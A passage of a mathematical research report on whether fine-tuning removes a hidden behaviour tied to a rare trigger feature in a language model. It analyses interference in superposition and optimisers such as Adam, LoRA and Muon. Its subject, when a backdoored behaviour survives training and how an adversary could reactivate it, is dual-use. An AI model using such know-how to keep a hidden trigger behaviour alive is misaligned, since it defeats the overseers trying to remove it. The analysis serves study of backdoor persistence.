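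A feature can be too rare to get a direction. When one of the five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution gave it no direction. If a model has a direction for a one-in-a-million trigger, some earlier training probably made the trigger matter.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from these toy models to real networks. But the basic condition, having more features to represent than dimensions, is easy to find in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores over 128,000 possible next tokens from a vector with 4,096 entries.

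If a model places feature directions at random, each one overlaps slightly with almost all the others and strongly with none. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so they average $1/d$. The typical overlap between two directions is therefore $1/\sqrt d$, or 1/64 for $d = 4{,}096$. A feature's largest overlap with any other is higher. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, reports that this largest overlap averages about 0.15 across 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where the typical overlap is 0.036. Its exact formula gives about 0.08 for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions. (Its shortcut, $\sqrt{\ln n/d}$ for $n$ features, is too low by a factor of nearly $\sqrt2$ at these sizes.)

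### A feature that never fired can look well covered

Write a token's activation as a sum of the features that fire on it, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, where $f_j$ is a unit direction and $a_j$ is the feature's size on that token. Let $u$ be the direction of one rare feature, and $a$ its size when it fires. On a token where it fires,

$$x\cdot u = a + \sum_{\text{other } j} a_j\,(f_j\cdot u).$$

The first term is the feature's own signal and the sum is interference. Squaring and averaging over all tokens gives the feature's own part, which is $pa^2$ as before, plus the average squared interference. (The cross term drops out if the interference averages to zero on the tokens where the feature fires.)

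The second moments along any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to the trace of $C$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. A random direction therefore gets $\operatorname{tr}(C)/d$ on average, and exactly that if the energy is spread evenly:

$$u^\top C u \;\approx\; pa^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{d}.$$

Before the learned gain, RMS normalisation gives a layer with $d = 4{,}096$ a trace of 4,096. If a feature of size 8 in this layer fires on one token in a million, its own part is $64/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.000064$. The interference is about 1, which is some 15,600 times larger.

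| How often the feature fires | Firings in 5 million tokens | Own part | Second moment along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 0.0064 | 1.0064 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.000064 | 1.000064 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows are practically indistinguishable. Any conclusion based only on the second moment, whether from the upper bound or from a threshold, is the same for a feature that fired 500 times as for one that never fired.

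To see where the 1 comes from, suppose that 64 features of size 8 fire on every token, which gives a squared length of 4,096. Each contributes $\pm 8/64 = \pm 0.125$ along $u$. With random signs, the 64 contributions add up to about $\sqrt{64}\times 0.125 = 1$ in magnitude. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that sparse activity can keep typical interference small even where directions overlap. Here the interference is small on any one token, about 1 compared with a feature size of 8, but it is present on all five million tokens, while the rare feature's own signal is present on only five.

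Counting how often a feature fires gives a very different picture of the same dataset. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, treat a feature as unsupervised if the fine-tuning data never activate it. Their estimate of the data needed to cover a feature matches the $3/n$ rule for features that never fire in a sample. For the one-in-a-million feature, it is about three million tokens at 95% confidence. A firing count is the better guide to whether the data contained any information about the feature, but it doesn't measure how much training changed the layer's response.

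Individual firings are still easy to spot in this example. If the interference were Gaussian, about 160 of the five million tokens would have a component above 4 by chance, and almost certainly none would have one above 6. About 98% of real firings would exceed 6. Real interference probably has heavier tails, because related features fire together, so someone still has to read the tokens. The method fails for a feature of size 3, because nearly 7,000 tokens would exceed 3 by chance.

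### The same split for the update

Putting the two parts of $x_t\cdot u$ into the formula for one step of gradient descent gives

$$\Delta W u \;=\; \underbrace{-\,\eta\,p\,a\,\bar\delta_{\text{fire}}}_{\text{own part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{other } j} (f_j\cdot u)\, g_j}_{\text{interference part}}, \qquad g_j = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_t a_{j,t}\,\delta_t .$$

Here $g_j$ is the change that feature $j$'s firings make to the layer's response along $f_j$. The own part points towards lower loss on the tokens where the rare feature fires, and it recurs at every step until the error there is gone. The interference part sums the changes from other features' firings, each scaled by an overlap that may be positive or negative.

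The interference part is usually longer than the own part. Suppose one step averages over $N$ = five million tokens, and all error signals have length 1 and are unrelated to the activations, so they cancel except for random fluctuations. The interference part then has length about $\eta/\sqrt N = 0.00045\,\eta$. The own part of the one-in-a-million feature has length at most $0.000008\,\eta$, even if its five error signals all point the same way.

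If $u$ is random with respect to the weight change over a whole run, $\Delta Wu$ typically has length $\|\Delta W\|_F/\sqrt d$. The original response $Wu$ to a random direction typically has length $\|W\|_F/\sqrt d$. So a run that changes a matrix by 2% of its Frobenius norm changes the response to a random direction by about 2% of the typical response, whether or not a feature along that direction ever fired.

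### When interference leaves a hidden behaviour in place

Let $r = Wu$ be the response that produces the hidden behaviour. Removing the behaviour at this layer means subtracting something close to $r$. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a change in a random direction has about 1/64 of its length along $r$, and is as likely to strengthen the response as to weaken it. An interference part as long as $r$ would therefore change the response along $r$ by about 1.6% and add a perpendicular component nearly as long as $r$. That component may affect later layers, but it doesn't cancel the behaviour.

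This assumes that the error signals on ordinary tokens are unrelated to $r$, which isn't always true. On an ordinary token, the component along $u$ is about 1, so the layer adds roughly one eighth of its full triggered response, with a random sign. If this addition affects the model's answers, it causes errors that training corrects. Under squared error, the correction is proportional to the second moment along $u$, which is about 1 here from interference alone. Training would therefore erase the hidden response at the full rate set by that second moment, even if the trigger never fired.

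The leak matters here only if it affects the loss. A unit that outputs nothing until the component along $u$ exceeds 4 would block the leak on nearly every ordinary token, much as the negative biases do in Elhage's networks. A behaviour that is hidden on ordinary prompts presumably has some filter of this kind, because a large leak would be noticeable. A good filter keeps the interference part unrelated to $r$, but if the filter is poor, fine-tuning on ordinary data can gradually remove the behaviour.

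In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a sequence of artificial tasks with known features to look for a link between overlap and forgetting. They tracked each feature's strength (the length of its internal vector) and its overlap (how much other features' vectors project onto it). Overlap alone did not predict forgetting. The largest losses were in features that were both weak and heavily overlapped, while strong features were retained even when they shared directions with other features. This suggests that a strongly represented trigger would be more likely to survive fine-tuning. However, the training replayed samples from old tasks, so old features kept firing, unlike a trigger absent from the fine-tuning data.

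### When interference could remove it

Which features overlap in a trained model depends partly on which ones fire together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to give features that fire together directions at right angles to each other. When space was short, the networks placed these features side by side, and when it was shorter still, they merged them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. Words with related meanings formed clusters, most clearly when the compressed vector was short or training used weight decay. Interference within a cluster helped the network reconstruct its input. For example, "December" contributed to reconstructing "Christmas".

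Within a cluster, the terms of the interference sum can have the same sign and add up. Suppose ten perpendicular feature directions each overlap $u$ by 0.3, and training changes the response along all ten by the same amount $g$. The response to $u$ then changes by $3g$. If the overlaps were 1/64 with random signs, it would typically change by about $0.05g$. This is one way fine-tuning generalises. Training a model to refuse many kinds of harmful request can change its response to an unseen kind whose direction overlaps theirs. Training could also remove a hidden behaviour whose trigger lies in such a cluster, even if that behaviour never appears in the data.

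Features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions in Elhage's networks. If $u = -f$ for some common feature $f$, then $\Delta Wu = -\Delta Wf$, so every change to the response along $f$ appears with the opposite sign in the response to the trigger.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish incidental from structural sharing. Sharing is incidental when, for example, a model reuses dimensions for "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" because they almost never occur together. It is structural for features such as the days of the week, whose relations the model has to represent. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters seems more likely to share space incidentally. A trigger with a meaning, such as a topic or a date, may share space structurally with features in the fine-tuning data, and training on those features could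 also change the layer along the trigger's direction.

Fine-tuning may also change the directions that represent features. Chen, Zhu and Wang argue that training on narrow data, in which the same few features fire together on nearly every example, pushes a model to merge those features into one direction, so that an input with one of them later activates the rest. Their argument assumes that every feature has its own row of weights in a larger, hypothetical matrix, which is an idealisation. Even if the argument holds, the merging would not include a trigger feature that never fires in the data.

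Some evidence from real models suggests that fine-tuning changes features that encode content unrelated to the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) finds that such features made up 50% of the "flipped" features at layer 7 after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 40% after training on tool use. Wide interference would produce this pattern, but so would changes in earlier layers, and the counts don't show whether any behaviour was lost.

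### Computing the two parts separately

Given $u$, $a$ and access to the training run, measuring the split takes little compute. It requires computing $x_t\cdot u$ for every token at each step, and storing the error signal $\delta_t$ only where that value is high enough to count as a firing. Summing $-\eta\,a\,\delta_t/N$ over the stored tokens gives the own part. The full change is the final weights times $u$ minus the starting weights times $u$. Subtracting the own part from the full change leaves the interference, plus any effect of using an optimiser other than plain gradient descent.

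Then project both parts onto $r$. The share of the original response that training removed is

$$-\frac{(\Delta Wu)\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}.$$

Suppose $r$ has length 2, the own part has length 0.2 and points directly opposite $r$, and the interference part has length 1.5, with a component of 0.02 along $r$. Measured by projection onto $r$, training removed only $(0.2 - 0.02)/2 = 9\%$ of the original response to $u$, even though the response moved by about 1.5, three quarters of its original length.

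The change along $u$ is easier to interpret when compared with changes along directions that carry no feature. Such a direction can be made by writing $u$ as a sum of eigenvectors of $C$ and flipping the signs of the coefficients at random. It has the same second moment as $u$ and the same mix of eigenvectors, but no special relation to the trigger. The changes along a few hundred such directions give a baseline. If the change along $u$ opposes $r$ much more than the baseline changes do, while the own part is negligible, then either related features or a leak into ordinary tokens caused the change. If a second run is feasible, repeating the training without the tokens on which the feature fires gives a more direct check.

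### What else a triggered prompt contains

In the running example, a triggered token has a squared length of about 4,096, and the trigger supplies 64 of it. The other 98% comes from ordinary features, such as the topic, the grammar and the fact that someone is making a request. If $x_{\text{rest}}$ is that ordinary part, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta W x = \Delta W x_{\text{rest}} + a\,\Delta W u .$$

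The first term can be large even if the second is exactly zero. For example, training on refusals may make the layer push towards refusal whenever certain request features are present. A triggered request with those features gets the same push, so the model may now refuse it even though the layer's response to the trigger is unchanged.

A test based only on the answers to triggered prompts would count this as a removal. The behaviour could return on a prompt that contains the trigger but fewer of the features that training tied to refusal. An adversary can look for such prompts, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* points out that crafted inputs can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. Building $C_{\text{trigger}}$ from paired prompts avoids this mistake, because the subtraction removes most of $x_{\text{rest}}$.

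### Uneven spectra

Real spectra are very uneven. For the power law with exponent 1.2 and 3,072 inputs, scaled so that the eigenvalues average 1, the largest eigenvalue is about 670, the middle one 0.10 and the smallest 0.044. A random direction still has a second moment of about 1, but most of that comes from small overlaps with a few top eigenvectors. Half of its squared length lies along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are less than a tenth of the average.

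Ivanov and colleagues describe a feature by the share of its squared length in each eigenspace of a matrix. Their matrix comes from the weights and counts every feature equally, whereas $C$ also reflects how often and how strongly each feature fires. Computed for $C$, these shares are the $c_i^2$, which determine how fast each part of $u$ trains. The table applies them to least squares after 1,000 steps at the highest stable learning rate. It assumes that the starting errors along the eigenvectors are equal in length and at right angles to each other in the output space. Every leak counts as an error in least squares, so interference does the most to erase a hidden response in this case.

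| Position of $u$ | Second moment | Distance left to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Along the 10th eigenvector | 42 | 0% |
| Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Random | about 1 | 68% |
| 10% of squared length along the 10th eigenvector, 90% along the last | 4.3 | 83% |
| Along the last eigenvector | 0.044 | 88% |

The fourth row repeats the mixed case from the five-eigenvalue example, using a realistic spectrum. A rare feature that lies entirely in the low-energy tail is easier to recognise because its second moment is small.

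The unevenness makes interference easier to filter out when searching for firings, because most of it lies along known high-energy directions, which a detector can give less weight. Taking the dot product of each activation with $C^{-1}u$, scaled so that $u$ scores 1, gives the linear detector with the least interference. For a random $u$ in this spectrum, the typical interference falls from 1 to about 0.3, so a feature of size 3 becomes about as easy to find as one of size 10 was before.

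### Does superposition speed up rare features?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* that superposition lets a network learn rare and common features at nearly the same rate. If fine-tuning worked the same way, rarity would do little to protect a hidden behaviour.

The model has 1,024 features, and the $i$th fires with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. A fixed "teacher" multiplies each feature by $i^{-\beta}$, and a "student" learns to imitate it by stochastic gradient descent on fresh samples. In the version without superposition, the student has a separate dimension for every feature. It learns each feature at a rate proportional to that feature's second moment, and in mid-training the loss falls as a power of time with exponent $(\alpha+2\beta-1)/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0$ the exponent is 0.09, so the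 loss falls very slowly.

In the other version, a fixed random matrix compresses the features into fewer dimensions, the student learns a matrix that acts on the compressed vector, and a ReLU with a learned bias cleans up the output. The exponent was close to 1 for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ they tried. When the first student had learned about 400 features and the rest were still near their starting values, the second student was improving on all 1,024 at once.

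Their explanation uses the same formula as the interference estimate. The second-moment matrix of the compressed vectors, averaged over random compressions into $K$ dimensions, is $\operatorname{tr}(C)/K$ times the identity, so every direction trains at the same rate. They also work out the opposite extreme, in which each group of features shares a single dimension. A group's rate is then the number of members times the sum of their second moments, so clustering speeds up learning even more, but it also confuses the members with each other.

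The average over compressions doesn't describe any single one, though. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the most frequent feature alone supplies about 18% of the energy, so in any single compression to 512 dimensions the largest eigenvalue is roughly 90 times the average eigenvalue or more. The linear analysis also doesn't produce the exponent of 1, which appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and Chen and colleagues don't explain its origin. The speed-up applies to the middle of training. Later, the compressed student plateaus, unlike the full-width student, because it has too few dimensions for all the features. Training the compression too gave almost the same exponents, between 0.99 and 1.08, so the result doesn't depend on keeping the directions fixed. The model has no attention layers, and the study does not cover fine-tuning.

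For hidden behaviours, the choice of teacher matters more than any of these. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher copies every feature to the output, and with larger $\beta$ it copies them more weakly. Once a student has learned from the common features to pass its compressed vector through, it has learned most of what it needs for the rare ones. A hidden behaviour, by contrast, is an exception to the rule that the common features follow. The experiment supports the idea that interference can spread a shared rule to rare features, but it doesn't test whether interference removes a stored exception.

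### How far to trust directions from sparse autoencoders

All of this requires a value for $u$, which often comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a benchmark with known directions against which researchers can check the learned ones. Its 16,384 features have realistic correlations and hierarchies, and each feature is a direction by construction, which should suit sparse autoencoders.

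The autoencoders had 4,096 directions and were trained on 200 million samples. Each learned direction was then used to detect the feature it matched best. The best design reached an F1 score (which combines missed firings and false alarms) of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers given the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Autoencoders with fewer directions than there are features tend to blend correlated features into one direction. As overlap between features increased, the matching pursuit design reconstructed the activations more accurately but matched the true features less well, so accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the learned directions are correct.

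The benchmark also tests rare features under favorable conditions. Its rarest features fire on about one sample in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in training. A trigger present in one sample in a million would fire about 200 times in the same data, and an autoencoder may not learn a direction for it.

Small errors in the estimated direction matter a great deal for rare features. An estimate that has a cosine of 0.9 with the true $u$ is off by 26 degrees and could contain 0.44 of some other direction $e$. If $e$ has a second moment of 100, the error adds 19 to the estimated second moment. If training changed the response to $e$ by one unit but left the response to $u$ untouched, the estimate would show a change of 0.44. This would be tolerable for a common feature, but for a rare one it can produce the entire apparent effect of training. Autoencoder directions are more useful for listing a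 trigger's likely neighbours, whose overlaps with $u$ help explain a large interference part.

A linear classifier is a poor substitute, despite its better score, because the calculation needs the direction that the feature *adds* to the activation. The classifier's weights give the best direction for *detecting* the feature, which, like $C^{-1}u$, tilts away from interfering common features. When the trigger is known, the difference between the average activation with it and without it estimates the added direction. In the even example, with a feature of size 8 and independent tokens, reaching a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction takes about 270 triggered tokens, and 0.99 takes about 3,150, even if the average without the trigger is known exactly. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger should need far fewer tokens.

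## How the optimiser changes the size of the update

The estimates so far assume plain gradient descent. Adding momentum or gradient clipping makes little difference to them. Momentum replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, whose rows are still sums of activations, so it acts mainly like a larger learning rate. Gradient clipping shortens a gradient that is too long without changing its direction. Adam, weight decay, LoRA and the newer matrix optimisers change how the update along a rare direction depends on the data, and in some cases change its size by orders of magnitude.

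### Adam leaves the span

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g_t$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$, then

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,\qquad \Delta w_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. This correction fades as training goes on. The small constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

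At the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its absolute value, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by one learning rate and only the gradient's sign matters. For a single token with gradient $\delta x^\top$, the rows of the update are multiples of $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ instead of $x$. The cosine between these two vectors is the mean of $|x_j|$ divided by the root-mean-square of $x_j$, which for Gaussian coordinates is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The component of each row outside the span of $x$ therefore has $\sqrt{1-2/\pi} \approx 0.60$ of the row's norm.

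In the layer with three inputs, the activation $(2, 1, -1)$ is orthogonal to $u = (1, -1, 1)$. The signs of its entries are $(1, 1, -1)$, and their dot product with $u$ is $-1$. If the error signal is positive, gradient descent does not change the layer's response to $u$, but Adam raises it by the learning rate.

In a wide layer, the component of 0.60 is spread over thousands of directions. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, this first step changes the response to the direction of $x$ about 85 times as much as the response to a typical direction orthogonal to $x$.

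As $\hat v$ averages over more tokens, the leak comes to depend on how much $\sqrt{\hat v}$ differs between weights. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives a bound on how far Adam steps leak out of a plane they are supposed to stay within. The leakage is at most proportional to how uneven Adam's scaling factors are, and it is zero if they are all equal, because Adam is then gradient descent with a different learning rate.

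If the error signals are unrelated to the activations, $\hat v$ for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is about the mean square of $\delta_i$ times $C_{jj}$, the mean square of coordinate $j$. Apart from a scale factor for each output, Adam then changes the response to $u$ as gradient descent would change the response to $u'$, where $u'_j = u_j/\sqrt{C_{jj}}$. This matters when some coordinates are much larger than others. Suppose that $u$ has entries of $\pm1/64$, and that one coordinate of the activation is 50 on every token while the rest are around 1. For $u$ to be a null direction, the other coordinates must cancel the large one's contribution of $50/64 = 0.78$ on every token. In $u'$ the entry for the large coordinate is 50 times smaller, so its contribution falls to $1/64$ and no longer cancels theirs, which leaves every token with a component of magnitude about 0.77 along $u'$.

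*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that passing projected gradients to Adam produces updates that are no longer orthogonal to the protected directions, which causes catastrophic forgetting in reinforcement learning. The paper solves this by projecting Adam's output.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured this leak in a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 Adam steps on eight examples, projecting every gradient onto the block formed by the 1% of input and output directions with the smallest singular values in each weight matrix. After training, 69% of the weight change lay outside the block. For a random matrix the figure would be 99.99%, so Adam moved much of the update out of the block, but far from all of it. Projecting Adam's step instead of the gradient stopped the leak and reduced the rise in loss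 on unrelated sentences from 0.72 to 0.13. These directions come from the weights rather than the activations, but Adam's rescaling breaks both kinds of projection for the same reason.

### One gradient on a quiet weight

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ also changes how far a rare feature can move the weights. Suppose that a weight receives one gradient $g$ late in training and zeros before and after. After $k$ further steps, $m = (1-\beta_1)\beta_1^k g$ and $v = (1-\beta_2)\beta_2^k g^2$, so $g$ cancels in the ratio apart from its sign. The movements add up to

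$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{k} = \eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,\left(1-\beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2}\right)} .$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the total update is about 32 times the learning rate. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which is common in language-model training, it is about 6 times. The size of the gradient doesn't affect this total unless the gradient is so small (below about $3\times10^{-7}$ for $\beta_2 = 0.999$) that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator.

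If the weight instead receives the same gradient once every $n$ steps, with $n$ well below 1,000, then $\sqrt v$ settles near $|g|/\sqrt n$ and each firing moves the weight by about $\sqrt n$ learning rates. Over a run, a feature that fires 100 times less often therefore moves its weight 10 times less, whereas gradient descent would move it 100 times less for the same error signals. When firings are more than about 1,000 steps apart, each one moves the weight by 32 learning rates however long the gap, so the total movement is proportional to the number of firings, as in gradient descent.

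Suppose a feature fires five times, at widely separated steps, in a run with a learning rate of 0.00001. If its gradients for a weight all have the same sign, and that weight gets no gradient at other steps, they can move it by 160 times the learning rate, or 0.0016. If a typical weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs is around 1/64, that is a change of about 10%. An embedding table fits this case best, unless the model also uses it to score the next token, because then every row gets a gradient at every step.

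*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this cancellation of size. When a method scales the gradient along an old task's direction by $1-\alpha$, their simplified model predicts that Adam's effective learning rate there rises by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$. The prediction matched their measurements in a network with 256 million parameters to within 8% for eight values of $\alpha$, although the simplified model is exact only when the direction coincides with a single weight. In a further test on eight text domains, the average loss of performance on earlier domains was 12.6 without any protection, 11.0 when both of Adam's averages used the projected gradient, and 9.1 when the average of squares used the original gradient instead.

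### Why shared weights lose the boost

In superposition, a rare feature usually shares its weights with other features, because its direction is spread over thousands of coordinates. Common features produce gradients in the same weights at every step, which keeps $v$ large. When the rare feature appears, its gradient is therefore small relative to $\sqrt v$.

Suppose each step averages over 1,000 tokens, coordinates and error signals are around 1 in size, and the errors on different tokens are unrelated. Common features give each weight a root-mean-square gradient of about $1/\sqrt{1{,}000} = 0.032$. A rare feature of size 8 along a random $u$ adds only 0.125 to each coordinate on one token, so its gradient is 0.000125. Summed over all 4,096 coordinates, the updates from one firing change the response to $u$ by about 0.25 learning rates per output, compared with 32 for a feature with a weight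 that no other feature uses. Five firings would change a typical response by 0.08% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Here Adam behaves much like gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta/0.032$, and the update along a rare direction is again roughly proportional to its second moment. Directions near the coordinate axes, or a few neurons that are almost always inactive, can still get a larger update than this.

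Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectra*, looked for this kind of crowding-out in pretraining. They computed the singular values of gradient matrices in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. About 1.5% of the directions, which they call the spike, had singular values 10 to 100 times larger than the rest. Dividing each token's loss by its frequency lowered the largest singular value by more than 25%. Shuffling the words within each sentence raised the leading singular values by up to 75%. Neither change had much effect on the remaining directions, the tail, so the spike seems to come mostly from frequent tokens and ordinary grammar.

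The spike held about 50% of the energy in Adam's average gradient $m$ but about 97% of the energy in its average squared gradient $v$. Tail updates were roughly 100 times smaller than they would have been if Adam had divided them by the tail's part of $v$ alone, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the spike suppresses learning in the tail.

The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a matrix of squares has no negative entries and its average alone forms one strong direction. If the gradients were independent Gaussian noise and $\beta_2$ were 0.95, that direction would hold about 95% of the energy in $v$. A nearly uniform $v$ also doesn't shrink the tail relative to the spike, since Adam divides both by nearly the same number. The measurements do suggest that Adam gives the tail no special boost and that the tail's gradients are much smaller to begin with.

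### Weight decay

AdamW, the usual version of Adam, multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\omega$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\omega$ is the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, this decay reduces the layer's response to every direction by about 0.1% over 10,000 steps. Halving the response would take about 6.9 million steps. In a LoRA run, the decay usually acts only on the adapter, so the frozen matrix doesn't shrink.

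Older code often adds the weight decay term to the gradient before Adam processes it. If a weight gets no gradient from the loss, the decay term is its only gradient, and Adam scales it up so that the weight shrinks by about one learning rate per step. A weight of 1/64 would then lose most of its size within a few thousand steps, while AdamW with the same settings would barely change it. The difference is much smaller for weights that regularly get gradients from common features.

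In pretraining, weight decay can account for most of the weights' movement. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter transformer for 10,000 steps using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5. In each block, about 80% of the squared movement away from the starting weights lay along one direction. Updates summed over 200 steps had cosines of up to about 0.3 with that direction, while single-batch gradients had cosines near 0.0004. Xu attributes this to momentum and Adam's rescaling, and found no such structure with SGD. Weight decay may also explain part of the result. If the learning-rate schedule ended at zero, decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights by about 92%, moving them along a fixed line, and batch gradients don't include this movement.

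### LoRA's random first factor

LoRA can change the response to $u$ even if $u$ is orthogonal to every activation in the data. To see by how much, let $G$ be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$, and the effective weight change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,G A_0^\top A_0 ,$$

up to LoRA's constant scale factor. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) extends this approximately to a whole run and interprets it as the full gradient plus random noise, $G(A_0^\top A_0 - I)$. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) reports that treating $A$ as frozen is accurate to within a term of order $\eta^3$, even though ordinary LoRA trains $A$ too.

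Suppose that all the training activations lie along one unit direction $v$, so that $G = g v^\top$. Then

$$\Delta W v = -\eta\,g\,\|A_0 v\|^2, \qquad \Delta W u = -\eta\,g\,(A_0 v)\cdot(A_0 u).$$

If the entries of $A_0$ are independent Gaussians and $u$ is orthogonal to $v$, then $A_0v$ and $A_0u$ are independent random vectors with as many entries as the rank. Their cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\text{rank}}$, so the leak along $u$ is about a quarter of the change along $v$ at rank 16 and about an eighth at rank 64. The scale of $A_0$ affects the speed of training but not this ratio.

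For a direction with a small eigenvalue, the leak can be far larger than the direction's own gradient. In the five-eigenvalue example, the first step of full fine-tuning changes the response in proportion to 100 along the most common direction and 0.01 along the rarest. With rank-16 LoRA, the most common direction leaks about 25 into the rarest, about 2,500 times the rarest direction's own 0.01. By the time training has completed the top three directions, their combined leak is about 0.43, while gradient descent would cover 0.049 along the rarest direction in 1,000 steps.

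These leaks, like interference, will usually be mostly perpendicular to the hidden response, so a LoRA run can change the response to a trigger substantially without removing the behaviour.

If $A$ were completely frozen, rank-16 LoRA would leave the 4,080 directions orthogonal to its rows unchanged, whatever the data. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) describes LoRA this way, as compressing the gradient through a subspace that random initialisation leaves "generic", and argues for choosing the subspace from gradients measured during training. The unchanged directions would then depend on the data again.

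### Muon

Muon treats the gradient as a matrix and makes its singular values nearly equal. If $G = USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the idealised update without momentum is $-\eta UV^\top$. Its rows are still weighted sums of the gradient's rows, so the update is still zero along directions in the null space of $C$. But a small nonzero eigenvalue of $C$ no longer implies a small update along its eigenvector.

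In the least-squares example, suppose the five starting errors have length 1 and are perpendicular in the output space. The singular values of the gradient are then 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the same as the eigenvalues. Muon replaces them all with 1, so at a learning rate of 0.005 it reaches the target along all five directions in 200 steps. Gradient descent at the same learning rate needs 13,863 steps to halve the error along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

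Real implementations only approximate $UV^\top$, so their updates are less equal across directions. They divide the gradient by its overall norm, then apply about five rounds of a polynomial, known as Newton–Schulz iteration. With the standard coefficients, each round multiplies a very small singular value by 3.44, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. Singular values below about 0.2% of the norm therefore stay below 1. At the first step in the example, the rarest direction gets an update of about 0.05, a twentieth of what the common directions get, whereas gradient descent would give it a ten-thousandth. As the errors along the common directions shrink, the norm falls and the rare direction's update catches up with theirs.

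Larger steps along rare directions don't always produce more learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, Huang and colleagues found that the gradient varies steadily more between batches, relative to its average, towards the smallest singular values. If each step's output direction is random, 1,000 steps of length $\eta$ add up to a change of only about $32\eta$. As with LoRA, training would then change the response to a trigger without removing much of the hidden behaviour.

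Huang and colleagues also report that Newton–Schulz iteration rotates the tail directions. The best match between a gradient's singular directions and those of the processed matrix fell from about 0.85 at the top to nearly 0.1 in the tail. This drop probably overstates the damage. When the iteration makes many singular values almost equal, their directions are no longer well defined, and tiny rounding errors can rotate them while hardly changing the update.

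### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo and SOAP also even out the gradient, but they use averages collected over many steps. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) explains that many adaptive optimisers multiply the gradient by a negative power of some matrix. For Adam this matrix is diagonal, so it scales each weight's gradient separately. Shampoo uses two smaller matrices, $L$ and $R$, which are running sums or averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$. In one common form, its update is $-\eta L^{-1/4} G R^{-1/4}$.

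If $L$ and $R$ come from a single gradient, the powers cancel its singular values exactly and the update is $-\eta UV^\top$, the same as Muon's. SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$, runs Adam there and rotates the result back. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) shows that SOAP's update also reduces to $UV^\top$ if momentum is off and Adam acts as a sign function.

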